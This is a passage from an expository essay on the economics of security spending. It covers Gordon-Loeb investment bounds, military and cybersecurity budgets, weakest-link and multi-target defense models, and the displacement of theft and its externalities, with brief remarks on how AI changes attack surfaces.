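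z = ln(x)/x,

where ln is the natural logarithm. The expected loss that remains is 1/x million dollars.

| Loss prevented by the first dollar | Best spending | Remaining expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| $10.00 | $230,000 | $100,000 |
| $2.72 | $368,000 | $368,000 |
| $1.37 | $230,000 | $730,000 |
| $1.00 or less | $0 | $1,000,000 |

The ceiling of 1/e, about 37 percent, applies only when x equals e, about 2.72. At any other value of x the company should spend less, because security works either so well that a little is enough or so badly that it is hardly worth buying. A company that treated 37 percent as a target would usually spend too much.

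The best amount to spend does not always rise with vulnerability. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), Gordon and Loeb's guide to their model, written with Lei Zhou, uses the example of an invented manufacturer with several data sets. If a data set would cost $100 million if breached and has a 20 percent chance of a breach, the company should spend $4 million on protecting it. For a data set of the same value with an 80 percent chance of a breach, the guide's formulas give only $3 million. The guide assumes that spending reduces risk more where vulnerability is greatest, so the first few million dollars remove most of the risk to the second data set.

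The 37 percent applies only to the company's own losses. If customers stood to lose another $1 million on average from the same breach, the ceiling on the level of spending that would be best for everyone would double to about $736,000. The company has no reason of its own to consider its customers' losses when deciding how much to spend.

The ceiling does not hold for every function that meets Gordon and Loeb's conditions, a question they had left open. Hausken gave the first counterexamples, using functions that broke some of those conditions, such as ones in which early spending has little effect and later spending has more. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, found functions that meet every condition and still call for spending close to 50 percent of the expected loss. When he dropped a technical requirement about the curve's smoothness, the figure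 could be arbitrarily close to 100 percent.

Willemson started by observing that money can remove some threats completely. Suppose a company expects to lose $1 million, complete protection costs $990,000, and each dollar spent on it removes the same amount of risk. Each dollar then prevents slightly more than a dollar of loss, so the company should buy complete protection, which costs 99 percent of the expected loss. Willemson's functions come very close to this case.

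The ceiling holds whenever the breach function is "log-convex", meaning that no dollar removes a larger percentage of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. Ebel and Mitra (2022), in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, cite independent proofs of this by Baryshnikov and Lelarge. The breach function in the $990,000 example is not log-convex, because the last dollar removes all the remaining risk.

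Even when the breach function passes, an attacker who reacts can push spending far above the ceiling. In Ebel and Mitra's model, the owner moves first, and the attacker then decides how many times to try. In one of their examples, a successful breach costs the owner 10 and earns the attacker 10, and each attempt costs the attacker 1. Without further spending, an attempt succeeds 75 percent of the time, and the attacker does best by making about 1.9 attempts. As the owner spends more, the attacker at first tries more often, up to about 3.7 attempts, because one or two are no longer likely to succeed. Beyond that, the attacker makes fewer attempts, and gives up when spending reaches 6.9, which Ebel and Mitra call the price of deterrence.

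In this example, the owner's best choice is to spend enough to deter the attacker. A Gordon-Loeb calculation that treated the 75 percent as a fixed chance of a breach would give a figure of only 1.7, against an expected loss of 7.5. The best amount is four times that figure, or 92 percent of the expected loss. Ebel and Mitra found that the best amount is generally well above the Gordon-Loeb figure. They also found that it can jump after a slight change in the system's initial vulnerability, as the owner switches between deterring the attacker completely and accepting less than complete deterrence.

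All these results depend on how quickly spending reduces the chance of a breach, and there is little evidence about that. In a follow-up paper, *Extending the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson discussed a study of email viruses in which Tanaka and Matsuura reported that one of Gordon and Loeb's two families of breach functions fitted their data better. Willemson pointed out that they had compared only those two, that other families might fit better, and that several functions could produce the same measurements. He concluded that researchers would need more data before favoring any particular breach function.

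## What people, firms and states spend on security now

States spent $2,887 billion on their armed forces in 2025, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2026). This was 2.5 percent of world output, the highest share since 2009, but far below the 50 percent of output that each of two equal rivals would spend in the simplest contest model. Spending on computer security products and services is about 0.2 percent of world output.

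### Armed forces

SIPRI's total covers armed forces, defense ministries, military space programs and paramilitary forces fit for military operations. It includes pay, pensions, weapons and research, and it counts military aid as spending by the donor. It excludes civil defense and veterans' benefits. Because it combines arms for attack with arms for protection, it overstates the share that an invading country spends on security.

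| Military spending as a share of GDP | 2016 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine (estimate) | 3.7% | 40% |
| Israel | 5.2% | 7.8% |
| Russia (estimate) | 5.4% | 7.5% |
| Poland | 1.9% | 4.5% |
| United States | 3.4% | 3.1% |
| China (estimate) | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Japan | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| World | 2.2% | 2.5% |

Ukraine's military share comes close to the 50 percent in the model, but its partners helped cover the cost by giving or lending its government $52.2 billion in 2025. If that money counts as part of Ukraine's resources, the share falls to about 32 percent.

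NATO's *The Hague Summit Declaration* (June 2025) commits the alliance's members to spending 5 percent of GDP a year on defense and related purposes by 2035. At least 3.5 percent must go to core military spending, and the other 1.5 percent can go to purposes such as protecting infrastructure. By SIPRI's count, 23 of the 32 members met the previous target of 2 percent in 2025. SIPRI warned that NATO has said little about what belongs in the 1.5 percent, which may tempt governments to relabel civilian projects. Italy, for example, reportedly tried to count a bridge to Sicily.

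### Computer security

Gartner (2025), a market research company, forecast that buyers worldwide would spend $213 billion on information security in 2025, about a fourteenth of world military spending. The forecast covers software, network equipment and outside services, but not the wages of a company's own security staff. Those wages are the largest item in American security budgets, at about 37 percent, according to a 2026 survey of 500 executives by IANS, a cybersecurity research and advisory firm (Infosecurity Magazine, *AI the Top Priority for New Spend as Cyber Budgets Flatline*, 2026).

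Estimates of security's share of technology budgets vary widely. In IANS's 2025 survey, it was 10.9 percent, down from 11.9 percent a year earlier but up from 8.6 percent in 2020. RH-ISAC, a threat-sharing group for retail and hospitality companies, found a share of only 5.8 percent for 2025, according to Help Net Security's *CISOs grapple with AI demands within flat budgets* (2026). Yet the same companies spent an average of 0.75 percent of revenue on security and 3.9 percent on all information technology, which implies a share of 19 percent. Averages of different ratios can differ, but the threefold gap between 5.8 and 19 percent means that none of these shares is precise.

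### Guards, police and insurance

American state and local governments spent about $135 billion on police in 2021, according to the Urban Institute, a research organization. This was about 0.6 percent of the country's GDP. Munich Re, a company that insures other insurers, put worldwide premiums for insurance against cyberattacks at about $15 billion in 2024. Much of a premium pays for customers' losses, so adding premiums to losses would count some of the damage twice.

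The economists Samuel Bowles and Arjun Jayadev counted workers instead of dollars. In *Guard Labor* (2006), they estimated that about a quarter of the American labor force was guarding property or keeping order in some way. Their very broad definition included workplace supervisors, who also train people and organize work, as well as prisoners and the unemployed. Bowles and Jayadev included the unemployed because the threat of joining them disciplines people who have jobs.

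Their later article *One Nation Under Guard* (2014) counted only police, soldiers, private guards, court and prison staff, civilian employees of the military and weapons makers. These groups totaled 5.2 million people in 2011, about 3 percent of the labor force, and more than a million of them were private guards. This narrower count is closer to what this section calls security spending, although soldiers and weapons makers also contribute to attack.

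### What cybercrime costs, and who pays

In *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (2012), Ross Anderson and colleagues compared criminals' income with their victims' direct losses, indirect losses such as people avoiding online banking, and the cost of defense. Britain's Ministry of Defence asked for the study because of doubts about earlier, much larger estimates.

Old crimes that had moved online, such as tax and welfare fraud, cost a typical citizen a few hundred pounds a year. Payment card fraud cost a few pounds, and new crimes that depend on computers cost less than a pound. But for those new crimes, defense and indirect losses together may have come to ten times what the criminals earned. One network of hijacked computers sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 and earned its owners about $2.7 million. If other spammers earned money at the same rate, all spammers together earned about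 $8 million. The world probably spent more than $1 billion blocking spam that year.

Spam costs its recipients far more than it earns its senders, so in the model with simultaneous choices, recipients would spend far more than senders even if filtering were cheap and effective. These figures therefore don't show that θ is more than 100. They also don't show how much spam there would have been without the filters.

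Anderson and colleagues repeated the exercise in *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019) and found much the same pattern. By then, about half of all property crime was online. Payment fraud had more than doubled in value since 2012 but had fallen slightly as a share of all payments, so looking only at the total stolen would have given the false impression that payments were becoming less safe.

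### Why the shares are far below one half

Law and settled borders keep most property out of the contest that the simplest model describes. Suppose that only a fraction c of each side's output is open to seizure. At m = 1, each rival then spends c/2 of its resources on arms. Spending 2.5 percent on arms would mean that about 5 percent of output is open to seizure, which does not seem far-fetched for a world where most borders are peaceful. The share that Ukraine spends on arms rose more than tenfold once Russia was trying to take the country by force.

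Rivals can also divide property by negotiation, using their arms only as a threat. This spares them the damage of a fight, but they may not save much on arms, because the stronger side can demand more. Suppose they split equally whatever they save by not fighting, and divide the rest by strength. If a fight would destroy half of all output, each puts 33 percent of its resources into arms, rather than 50 percent. For the figure to fall to 2.5 percent, a fight would have to destroy about 97 percent of output, as a nuclear war might but few other conflicts would.

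Low decisiveness cannot explain much of the gap by itself. If everything were open to seizure, m would have to be about 0.026 to produce a share of 2.5 percent. A side that spent twice as much as its rival would then have only a 50.4 percent chance of winning, and it is hard to believe that military spending matters so little.

A prize may also be worth much less to the attacker than to the owner. A conqueror can seize a factory, but its engineers may flee and its customers may go elsewhere. An attacker that is already rich gains less from each additional province. If θ is 1 and the attacker values the prize a fortieth as much as the owner does, the owner in the model with simultaneous choices spends 2.4 percent of the prize's value on defense. This explanation works better for conquest than for the theft of money, which is worth about as much to the thief as to the victim.

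Security budgets leave out the time people spend on security. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, estimated in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009) that one minute a day of every American internet user's time was worth $15.9 billion a year. Choosing passwords and checking web addresses can easily take that long. An office worker who spends ten minutes of an eight-hour day on logins and security checks gives up 2 percent of working time. Across a whole staff, that time is worth more than most companies' entire security budget.

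Projects that never happen are even harder to count. In a survey of 201 American security leaders, 82 percent said their organizations had paused an AI project over security concerns in the past year, according to Cognizant's *Cybersecurity's new AI baseline* (2026). Cognizant sells security services, and a pause may be short, so the figure is weak evidence of how much output was lost. Hidden costs could well be larger than recorded ones, but they would have to use up nearly half of world output to close the gap with the model. Law and settled borders therefore remain the more likely main reason for the gap.

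### Why spending alone does not reveal the balance

A strong advantage for defense could also produce the same 2.5 percent. In the model where an owner must produce what it protects, that share is enough to deter all attacks if θ is about 0.026. The spending figure alone is not enough to tell whether defense has that large an advantage or whether law and custom keep most people from attacking.

Ukraine spent $84.1 billion on its military in 2025 and Russia spent $190 billion, a ratio of 44 cents to the dollar. This does not mean that θ is 0.44. SIPRI's figure for Ukraine leaves out the value of weapons that partners donated from their own stocks, while its figure for Russia includes nuclear forces and troops guarding other borders. SIPRI also converts both budgets at market exchange rates, and a dollar may buy more soldiers or shells in one country than in the other. Finally, Ukraine has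 lost territory, so its spending has not bought complete safety.

Spending also rises with wealth. China's military budget grew by 62 percent after inflation between 2016 and 2025 but stayed at 1.7 percent of GDP. Military spending in Europe rose by 14 percent in 2025, which SIPRI attributes mainly to the war in Ukraine and doubts about American protection. A country that can no longer count on an ally has to pay for more of its own defense, even if θ stays the same. American spending fell by 7.5 percent that year, mainly because Congress approved no new military aid to Ukraine.

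Companies respond to other pressures too. Gartner lists both regulation and rising threats among the reasons security spending is growing. IANS found that a company's ownership and financial performance mattered most for budget growth in 2026. Security budgets rose at 71 percent of companies backed by venture capital and 52 percent of publicly listed ones. A difference in appetite for growth is at least as likely to explain this gap as a difference in threats.

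Vendors' sales efforts also affect spending. *AI is now leading driver of new cybersecurity spending* (Jones, 2026) cites IANS researchers who said that sellers were flooding security teams with new AI tools. And an owner may spend less when attack gets easier, as in the models of a single owner and attacker.

### Security budgets in 2026

AI models began finding software flaws in large numbers in 2026, so software makers issued more urgent updates. Gartner describes this as a shock to the supply of known flaws, according to *Security vendors are outgrowing Gartner's 12.7% forecast*, a post on Software Strategies Blog, a personal blog that summarizes Gartner's paid research. If this made defense more expensive, we might expect security budgets to rise.

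Security budgets have so far risen only slightly faster than before. In IANS's 2026 survey, average security spending rose by 5 percent, as Jones reports. The 2025 increase was 4 percent, the lowest in five years (Hildreth, 2025, *IANS Research and Artico Search Release Security Budget Benchmark Report*). In the 2026 survey, 55 percent of companies kept their budgets flat or cut them, so large increases at a minority of companies must account for the average. ISG's *2026 Cybersecurity Study* (2026) also found an average increase of 5 percent, although 58 percent of its respondents called their budgets too small for the risks of AI.

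Companies changed what they bought more than how much they spent. In the IANS survey, 69 percent of respondents named AI as a priority for new money, and software rose from 29 to 35 percent of the average budget. Many companies in RH-ISAC's survey said AI had not meaningfully changed their total security spending, and some had paid for AI projects by cutting other spending.

Surveys by companies that sell security products or advice have produced very different results. Cognizant found that 97 percent of organizations had raised their budgets in the past year, 43 percent of them by more than 15 percent. In a survey by Exabeam, a security software company, 95 percent were raising budgets in 2026 and 74 percent were raising them by at least 10 percent, according to New Telegraph's *Cyber Threats*. The consultancy BCG surveyed roughly 300 security leaders and found that more than 80 percent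 were increasing budgets into 2027.

By contrast, ETR (2026), a technology research firm, found that the share of organizations planning increases of 10 percent or more fell from 40 percent in 2024 to 26 percent in 2026. The surveys covered different countries and sizes of company, which may explain part of the disagreement. But the sellers also have an interest in reporting strong demand. IANS and its partner Artico Search, which recruits security executives, would benefit from growing budgets too, so their finding of weak growth is more credible.

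Sales figures measure what customers have spent. Software Strategies Blog found that the latest quarterly revenue of 17 listed security vendors, for quarters ending between July and early October 2026, totaled $14.22 billion, up 21.6 percent from $11.69 billion a year earlier. Excluding a competitor that Palo Alto Networks bought during that year, the increase was 18 percent. The list omits Microsoft and Cisco and overrepresents young, fast-growing companies, so it probably overstates growth in the whole market.

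The timing and pattern of these sales are not clear evidence that AI's discovery of software flaws is driving them. In Gartner's series for listed vendors, growth was lowest at the end of 2024, at 10.9 percent, and has been above 14 percent in every quarter since, so the recovery began well before 2026. Of the three companies on the blog's list that specialize in finding and tracking software flaws, two grew by only 9.5 and 11 percent and the third shrank by 2.5 percent, although such companies might have expected the most new business. The blog's author thinks that larger security companies are taking over their work, which would mean that customers are spending the money with those companies instead.

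Forecasts of total security spending have barely changed. In September 2025, Gartner's *Forecast* (Upadhyay, Canales and colleagues, 2025) predicted that the world would spend $244 billion on information security in 2026. A year later, Gartner predicted $247.5 billion for that year, only 1.4 percent more. Spending on products that protect AI systems is expected to grow 83 percent in 2026, but Gartner (2026) puts it at $2.8 billion, about 1 percent of the total.

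Budgets may be slow to respond because many companies set them once a year. Holmes says in *AI Threats Are Reshaping Where Companies Spend Their Cybersecurity Budgets* that buyers at large companies have significantly raised their planned spending on AI models that detect flaws. But a security director interviewed for IT Brew's *What senior cybersecurity execs are considering for 2027 budgets* expected to fund AI by spending less on other tools. Some of the cost may also never appear in a security budget. Gartner thinks the main obstacle to fixing flaws quickly is testing the updates, which may take up engineers' time or, if rushed, lead to outages.

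## Why a defender must cover every way in

A warehouse with a steel front door and an unlocked loading bay is only as safe as the loading bay. Each owner in the models so far had a single defense, but most owners have many places to protect. An owner's attack surface is all the points where an attacker could get in or do harm. If a breach at any one point exposes everything, the owner faces weakest-link defense, in which the whole is only as safe as its least protected part.

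Hirshleifer coined the term "weakest link" in 1983, in a paper on how people's separate efforts combine into something they share. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates it with a city wall. If the wall's strength depends on the builders' combined work, extra effort anywhere helps. If the wall varies in height and attackers climb over the lowest point, only the height at that point matters. In the opposite case, called best shot, the city has several walls and only the highest one matters.

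### How the bill grows with the number of entry points

Suppose an owner wants a 90 percent chance of staying safe from an attacker who tries every entry point. With one entry point, the defenses can fail up to 10 percent of the time. With ten, all ten must hold, so each can fail only about 1 percent of the time. With a hundred, the limit is about 0.1 percent.

Suppose that spending x units on an entry point leaves it with an e^(−x) chance of failing, so that each unit removes about 63 percent of the remaining risk. Reducing that chance to q then costs ln(1/q) units at each entry point.

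| Entry points | Allowed failure at each | Spending at each | Total | Total if the attacker can try only one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 1.05% | 4.6 | 46 | 23 |
| 100 | 0.105% | 6.9 | 686 | 230 |

The total needed for defense grows faster than the number of entry points because the owner has more points to protect and must also make each one safer. For an owner with 1,000 units of resources, the share needed rises from 0.2 percent with one entry point to 4.6 percent with 10 and 69 percent with 100. The share rises much more slowly if each entry point brings in resources of its own, as a new shop does for a chain. At 100 units each, it would go from 2.3 percent to 4.6 percent to 6.9 percent.

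Defense costs much less when the attacker can afford only one attempt, because each point then needs to hold only 90 percent of the time. If attempts become cheap enough for the attacker to try all hundred points, the defender's costs triple, even though no point has become weaker.

The exponential formula gives a lower estimate of the defender's spending than the ratio form does. In the ratio form with m = 1 and θ = 1, an owner facing $1 of attack at every point would need to spend $9 to defend one point, about $944 in total for ten and about $95,000 for a hundred. Both calculations assume that the points fail independently. If a hundred doors have the same lock and one trick opens them all, the extra doors add little risk, and a single improvement to the lock's design protects every door.

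### When different people guard different points

Suppose three contractors each maintain a section of a wall, and each would lose $1 million if attackers got over it. Risk falls exponentially with effort, as before, but a unit of effort costs one contractor $20,000, another $50,000 and the third $200,000. The third contractor stops once the risk is down to 20 percent, because more effort would cost more than the losses it would be expected to prevent. The other two stop at the same height, since attackers could still get over the lowest section if they built higher. If work anywhere on the wall counted equally, the contractor with the lowest costs would do all of it and bring the risk down to 2 percent.

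In Varian's model, weakest-link systems become less reliable as more people join, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who finds the effort burdensome. Free riding, or leaving the work to others, is less of a problem because nobody can make up for a neighbor's neglect. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested the prediction that weakest-link groups would have the least free riding and best-shot groups the most. Their results strongly confirmed it.

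The three contractors would do best as a group if they brought the risk down to 9 percent, but the third has no reason to pay for that alone. Varian showed that a negligence rule can solve this problem when there are two parties. A court sets a standard of care, and if the system fails, a party that fell short of it pays for the other's losses. Making one party pay however careful it was generally doesn't work, because a party that is sure of compensation has little reason to maintain its own section.

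### When the attacker needs only one success

Clark and Konrad (2007), in *Asymmetric Conflict*, modeled a contest on several fronts in which the defender must win every one and the attacker needs only one. Even if the defense has an advantage on each front, the defender's payoff falls to zero when there are many fronts, and the defender sometimes surrenders without spending anything. If the outcomes on each front are independent, a defender with a 90 percent chance of holding each one has a 35 percent chance of holding all of ten and a 0.5 percent chance of holding all of fifty.

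Kovenock and Roberson (2010), in *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets*, found a simple formula for a similar contest, in which whichever side spends more at a target wins it. Suppose the defender values keeping the whole at V, the attacker values breaking in at W, and there are n targets, any one of which is enough for the attacker. In equilibrium,

defender's net gain = V − nW,

or zero if that figure is negative. Each extra target costs the defender as much as the whole prize is worth to the attacker. The table uses their solution with V = $100 and W = $10.

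| Targets | Defender's average spending | Chance that every target holds | Defender's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5 | 95% | $90 |
| 5 | $25 | 75% | $50 |
| 10 | $50 | 50% | $0 |
| 20 | $25 | 25% | $0 |

Spending rises with the number of targets at first, then falls as the defender starts to give up. With twenty targets, the defender leaves all of them unprotected half the time. More targets can therefore lower the share the defender chooses to spend, just as a high θ can for an owner with a single defense.

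In this model, both sides have to be unpredictable, because either could win by spending slightly more if it knew the other's plan. The attacker strikes at most one of the n targets, chosen at random. In one equilibrium that Kovenock and Roberson describe, the defender raises and lowers its spending at all the targets together, so attacking a second target would cost the attacker more without improving its chance of winning. In Clark and Konrad's model, the outcome at each target depends partly on luck, and the attacker strikes all of them.

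### Dividing a budget when the attacker can see the defenses

*Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (Powell, 2007) studies how a government should divide a limited budget among sites when terrorists choose their targets strategically. Suppose an attacker values three sites at 100, 50 and 10, the defender has 3 units to spend, and an attack on a site with x units of protection succeeds with probability e^(−x). The attacker sees the defenses and strikes where the expected gain is greatest.

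| How the defender divides 3 units | Site worth 100 | Site worth 50 | Site worth 10 | Attacker's best expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 1 | 1 | 1 | 36.8 |
| In proportion to value | 1.88 | 0.94 | 0.19 | 19.6 |
| To minimize the attacker's best gain | 1.85 | 1.15 | 0 | 15.8 |

The best division of the budget makes the two larger sites equally attractive and leaves the smallest with nothing, because even unprotected it is worth less to the attacker than the other two are with protection. The smallest site gets protection only when the budget passes 3.9 units. A defender who leaves a site unguarded may therefore be following a sensible plan.

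Powell (2009), in *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"*, found that a defender who moves first should keep the attacker's best gain as low as possible, even when the two value the sites differently. Among the sites that are then equally attractive, the attacker strikes the one whose loss hurts the defender least. If the attacker were going to strike a more painful one, the defender could protect it slightly more, and the attacker would prefer another.

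Powell's 2007 paper includes spending on border control, intelligence or counterterrorist operations, which can protect every site at once. When two sites in the example are equally attractive, the defender must split each extra unit between them, so a unit of shared protection is better if it is more than half as effective as a unit spent at a single site. Powell also considered threats that are partly natural, such as disease, and defenders who are unsure which targets terrorists prefer.

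Some protection cannot be divided among sites. A single guard who can stop any attack, but only at one site at a time, does best by moving unpredictably. If the guard always stays at a site worth 100, the attacker takes another worth 50. If the guard instead moves at random, spending two thirds of the time at the more valuable site and one third at the other, the attacker can expect only about 33 from either. *Analytical Stackelberg Resource Allocation in Sequential Attacker–Defender Games* (Iqbal, Chappell and Abbott, 2025) derives formulas for such random protection with any number of sites and defensive resources.

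### Why it can pay to wait for an attack

Owners often don't know which entry point is weakest until someone uses it. Böhme and Moore (2010) modeled this problem as an "iterated weakest link". The owner knows what each defense costs but has only a rough idea of what each possible attack would cost the attacker. In every round, the owner decides which defenses to add. The attacker, who knows the true costs, then uses the cheapest attack still available if it is profitable.

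In their example, the asset is worth $1 million and a successful attack costs the owner $25,000. There are 25 possible attacks, with expected costs that start at $15,000 and rise in steps of $1,000. An owner who knows these costs exactly buys eleven defenses, enough to block every attack that costs $25,000 or less, and suffers no attacks. The table shows what happens as the owner becomes less certain.

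| Uncertainty about attack costs | Defenses, if the owner can buy only at the start | Rounds with an attack | Defenses at the start, if the owner can add more later | Rounds with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
| 1 | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
| 8 | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

At an uncertainty level of 1, waiting leads to more attacks but raises the return on security spending from 31 to 53 percent, because the owner spends less on unneeded defenses. At higher levels, an owner with only one chance to buy defenses buys none, while one who can add them later still buys some at the start. If defenses require a large initial investment, owners who can add more later buy more of them at the start, at least when uncertainty is moderate.

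Böhme and Moore give the example of British banks, which replaced signatures with chips and PINs for card payments in shops. Fraud in shops fell, as the banks had expected. But criminals quickly moved to foreign cash machines that lacked the new protection and to purchases made without the card present, where losses rose much higher than the banks had forecast. Many banks then began issuing devices that check PINs for online payments.

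Waiting makes sense in this model because one successful attack costs only 2.5 percent of the asset's value. An owner that a single attack could ruin cannot learn by waiting to be attacked. Like Gordon and Loeb's ceiling, the model includes only the owner's losses. Böhme and Moore note that harm to others may justify government action even when waiting is best for the owner.

### When the attacker must get past every defense

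*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) lists among its arguments for an attacker's advantage that attackers need only one success, and among those for a defender's advantage that attackers must penetrate all the defenses. Both can be true of the same building, where a burglar can choose any of ten windows but must then get past an inner door, a guard and a safe.

An inner barrier that every route passes through can cancel the effect of having many entry points. If ten outer doors all lead to one vault, the owner can reach 90 percent safety by spending 2.3 units on the vault instead of 46 on the doors. Many computer networks follow a similar plan. Machines that must face the internet, such as mail servers, sit in an outer zone, and a second layer of defense separates them from sensitive files. *Resource Allocation in Two-Layered Cyber-Defense* (Atkinson and Kress,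 2023) analyzes this design. The plan works only for things that the owner can keep in the inner zone, so it can't protect goods that a shop has to leave on its shelves.

Several barriers in a row cost less than one strong barrier when extra spending on a single barrier soon brings poor returns. In the ratio form with θ = 1, a single layer that holds 99 percent of the time costs $99 for each $1 of attack. Two layers that each hold 90 percent of the time cost $18 together, even if the attacker spends $1 on each. Under the exponential formula, layers save nothing, because two layers with 2.3 units each stop 99 percent of attacks, the same as one layer with 4.6 units. Both results assume that the layers fail independently. A stolen master key that opens both would break that assumption.

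With alarms, the attacker's risk of being detected also grows with each step. If an intruder must take ten steps after getting in, and each has a 10 percent chance of setting off an alarm, the chance of finishing unnoticed is 35 percent. With twenty steps, it is 12 percent. Someone has to respond to the alarm before the intruder finishes, so alarms are less effective against a thief who needs only a few quick steps.

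Spare copies help against destruction but not against theft. In Kovenock and Roberson's model, if the attacker must win all n targets, the defender's net gain is V − W/n. Suppose a company keeps five copies of its customer records, with V = $100 and W = $10 as before. If the attacker wants to destroy the records, the company's net gain is $98. If the attacker wants to steal them, the company's net gain is only $50, because the attacker needs only one copy.

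### Removing entry points, isolating parts and recovering quickly

An owner can also shrink its attack surface. In the exponential example, closing one of a hundred entry points saves about 7.9 units. The owner no longer spends 6.9 units protecting that entry point, and it saves about 1 more because each of the others can now be slightly less safe. Closing half of them cuts total spending from 686 units to 308. But the owner also loses whatever a closed entry point was used for, such as deliveries through a loading bay.

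Isolating parts of the property limits what a single break-in can reach. Suppose the owner divides the hundred entry points among ten sealed compartments, each holding a tenth of the property. If each compartment has a 90 percent chance of staying safe, the owner loses 10 percent of the property on average, the same as before, but spending drops from 686 units to 456. The chance that at least one compartment is breached is now 65 percent, so this approach suits owners who can tolerate frequent partial losses.

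Fast recovery also lets an owner accept more break-ins. If backups and repairs could restore 80 percent of what an attack destroyed, the owner could accept a 50 percent chance of a successful attack and still lose only 10 percent on average. Protecting a hundred points would then cost 498 units, so the backups would be worth buying if they cost less than 188 units. Backups could not reverse deaths or the exposure of stolen secrets.

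*Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* models how people who share a network divide their money between protecting it and reducing their own losses under several types of threat. A private backup has an advantage in a weakest-link network, which is only as secure as its least protected member, because a careless neighbor cannot undo the backup.

### People as entry points

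Christiano's concern was that people have more to protect than a rival AI does. This is partly a weakest-link problem, because an attacker can kill people by cutting off any one of the things they need to live. He also thought his strategy-stealing assumption could fail because people can be persuaded or deceived. In Kovenock and Roberson's model, a group that needs air, water and food has three weakest links, while a program that can continue from any one of three separate copies is a best-shot system. With V = $100 and W = $10, the group's net gain is $70 and the program's is about $97.

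The comparison probably makes machines look safer than they are. A program needs electricity, cooling and working chips, and if its copies share a flaw, the same attack may work on all of them. People can also lower their risk by storing food and filtering their air, but these precautions add to the security share.

Persuasion is a weakest-link problem for any organization that gives many people access. Suppose an attacker sends a false request to each of 1,000 employees, and each has a 0.1 percent chance of granting it. The chance that at least one employee grants it is 63 percent. If each request also needs approval from a second person who is just as careful and judges it independently, the chance that at least one is approved falls to about 0.1 percent. However, every genuine request then takes a second person's time too.

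### How AI changes the number of points to cover

AI can watch entry points that owners lacked the staff to watch, by reading every access record, checking every camera and examining old programs for flaws. By showing owners where they are weakest, AI could also reduce the uncertainty that, in Böhme and Moore's model, makes it worthwhile to wait before adding defenses. In their example, cutting uncertainty from level 4 to level 1 raises the number of defenses at the start from seven to nine and lowers the share of rounds with an attack from 15.7 to 6.1 percent.

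AI tools also add entry points. An attacker who tricks an assistant that can read a company's email and change its files can use that access. If AI halved the cost of protecting each point but doubled the number of points from 100 to 200, the bill in the exponential example would rise from 686 units to 755. Attackers can use AI too. If it lets them try every point instead of one, the owner's bill rises even if the owner adds no new tools. Lohn considered 18 arguments about which side has the advantage in cyber conflict and 48 about its general character, and concluded that AI will strengthen some, weaken others and leave some unchanged.

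## How target choice and fixed costs burden small owners

In Powell's model, a government that protects one site makes its other sites more attractive to terrorists, and it bears the loss wherever they strike. When neighboring sites have different owners, an owner who buys protection may shift the loss to a neighbor through displacement, the movement of attackers from a better-protected target to a less protected one. Small owners are especially exposed to displacement because good protection often costs them a larger share of what they have.

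### Protection that thieves can see and protection they can't

A precaution's effect on neighbors depends on whether thieves can see it before choosing a target. Shavell (1991), in *Individual Precautions to Prevent Theft*, compared iron bars on a window, which a burglar sees from the street, with a safe, which the burglar finds only after breaking in.

If a street of 100 houses has ten burglaries a year, each costing the household $5,000, the expected annual loss is $500 per household. If bars cost $300 a year and burglars avoid any house that has them, the first household to install them gains $200 a year. The burglars rob another house instead, so the street still has ten burglaries a year, and $300 has been spent on bars.

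Once every house has bars, the bars no longer divert burglars to other houses. If burglaries then fall by half, each household saves $250 in losses but pays $300 for bars, leaving it $50 worse off than when nobody had them. Yet no household can safely remove its bars, because the only house without them would attract the burglars.

Safes have the opposite problem. Suppose a safe costs $350 a year and cuts the burglar's haul from $5,000 to $2,000. A household with a 10 percent chance of being burgled each year would reduce its expected loss by only $300, so it doesn't buy one. But if every household bought one, burglary would pay less everywhere, and the number of burglaries might fall. If it fell by half, each household's expected loss would drop from $500 to $100 a year, a saving of $400 for the $350 spent.

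Shavell proved that owners acting alone always buy less hidden protection than would be best for them as a group. With visible protection, they may buy too much or too little. He also considered counting thieves' gains, because stolen goods still exist and only the thieves' effort and the owners' precautions are used up. By that standard, owners acting as a group would buy too much protection. But an owner choosing a security share has no reason to count the thief's gain.

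### Hidden trackers in cars

The best evidence on hidden protection comes from Lojack, a small radio transmitter concealed in a car. After a theft, the police switch it on and follow the signal. Nothing on the outside shows which cars have one, so having a tracker makes a car no less likely to be stolen than any other. Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, could therefore treat any fall in car theft as a benefit to car owners in general.

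Lojack started in Massachusetts in 1986 and had reached 12 markets by the end of 1994. It needed the cooperation of local police, so it arrived in different cities at different times. According to *Lojack*, a set of lecture slides on the study, the data covered 57 cities with more than 250,000 people from 1981 to 1994 and included local economic conditions, policing and the age of the population. These controls matter because crime was changing rapidly in those years. Car theft fell by 50 percent in Boston after Lojack arrived, but a fall in any one city may have had other causes too.

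NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997) reports Ayres and Levitt's estimate that every three car trackers in a central city prevented one theft a year. The average theft cost about $4,000 for a car without a tracker and $1,000 for a car with one, so each tracker prevents about $1,300 of losses a year across the city. If 2 percent of cars are stolen each year, the tracker saves its own buyer about $60 a year. Ayres and Levitt estimated that less than 10 percent of the total benefit goes to the buyer or the buyer's insurer. In high-crime areas, an additional tracker was worth as much as 15 times its cost, mostly to people who hadn't paid for it.

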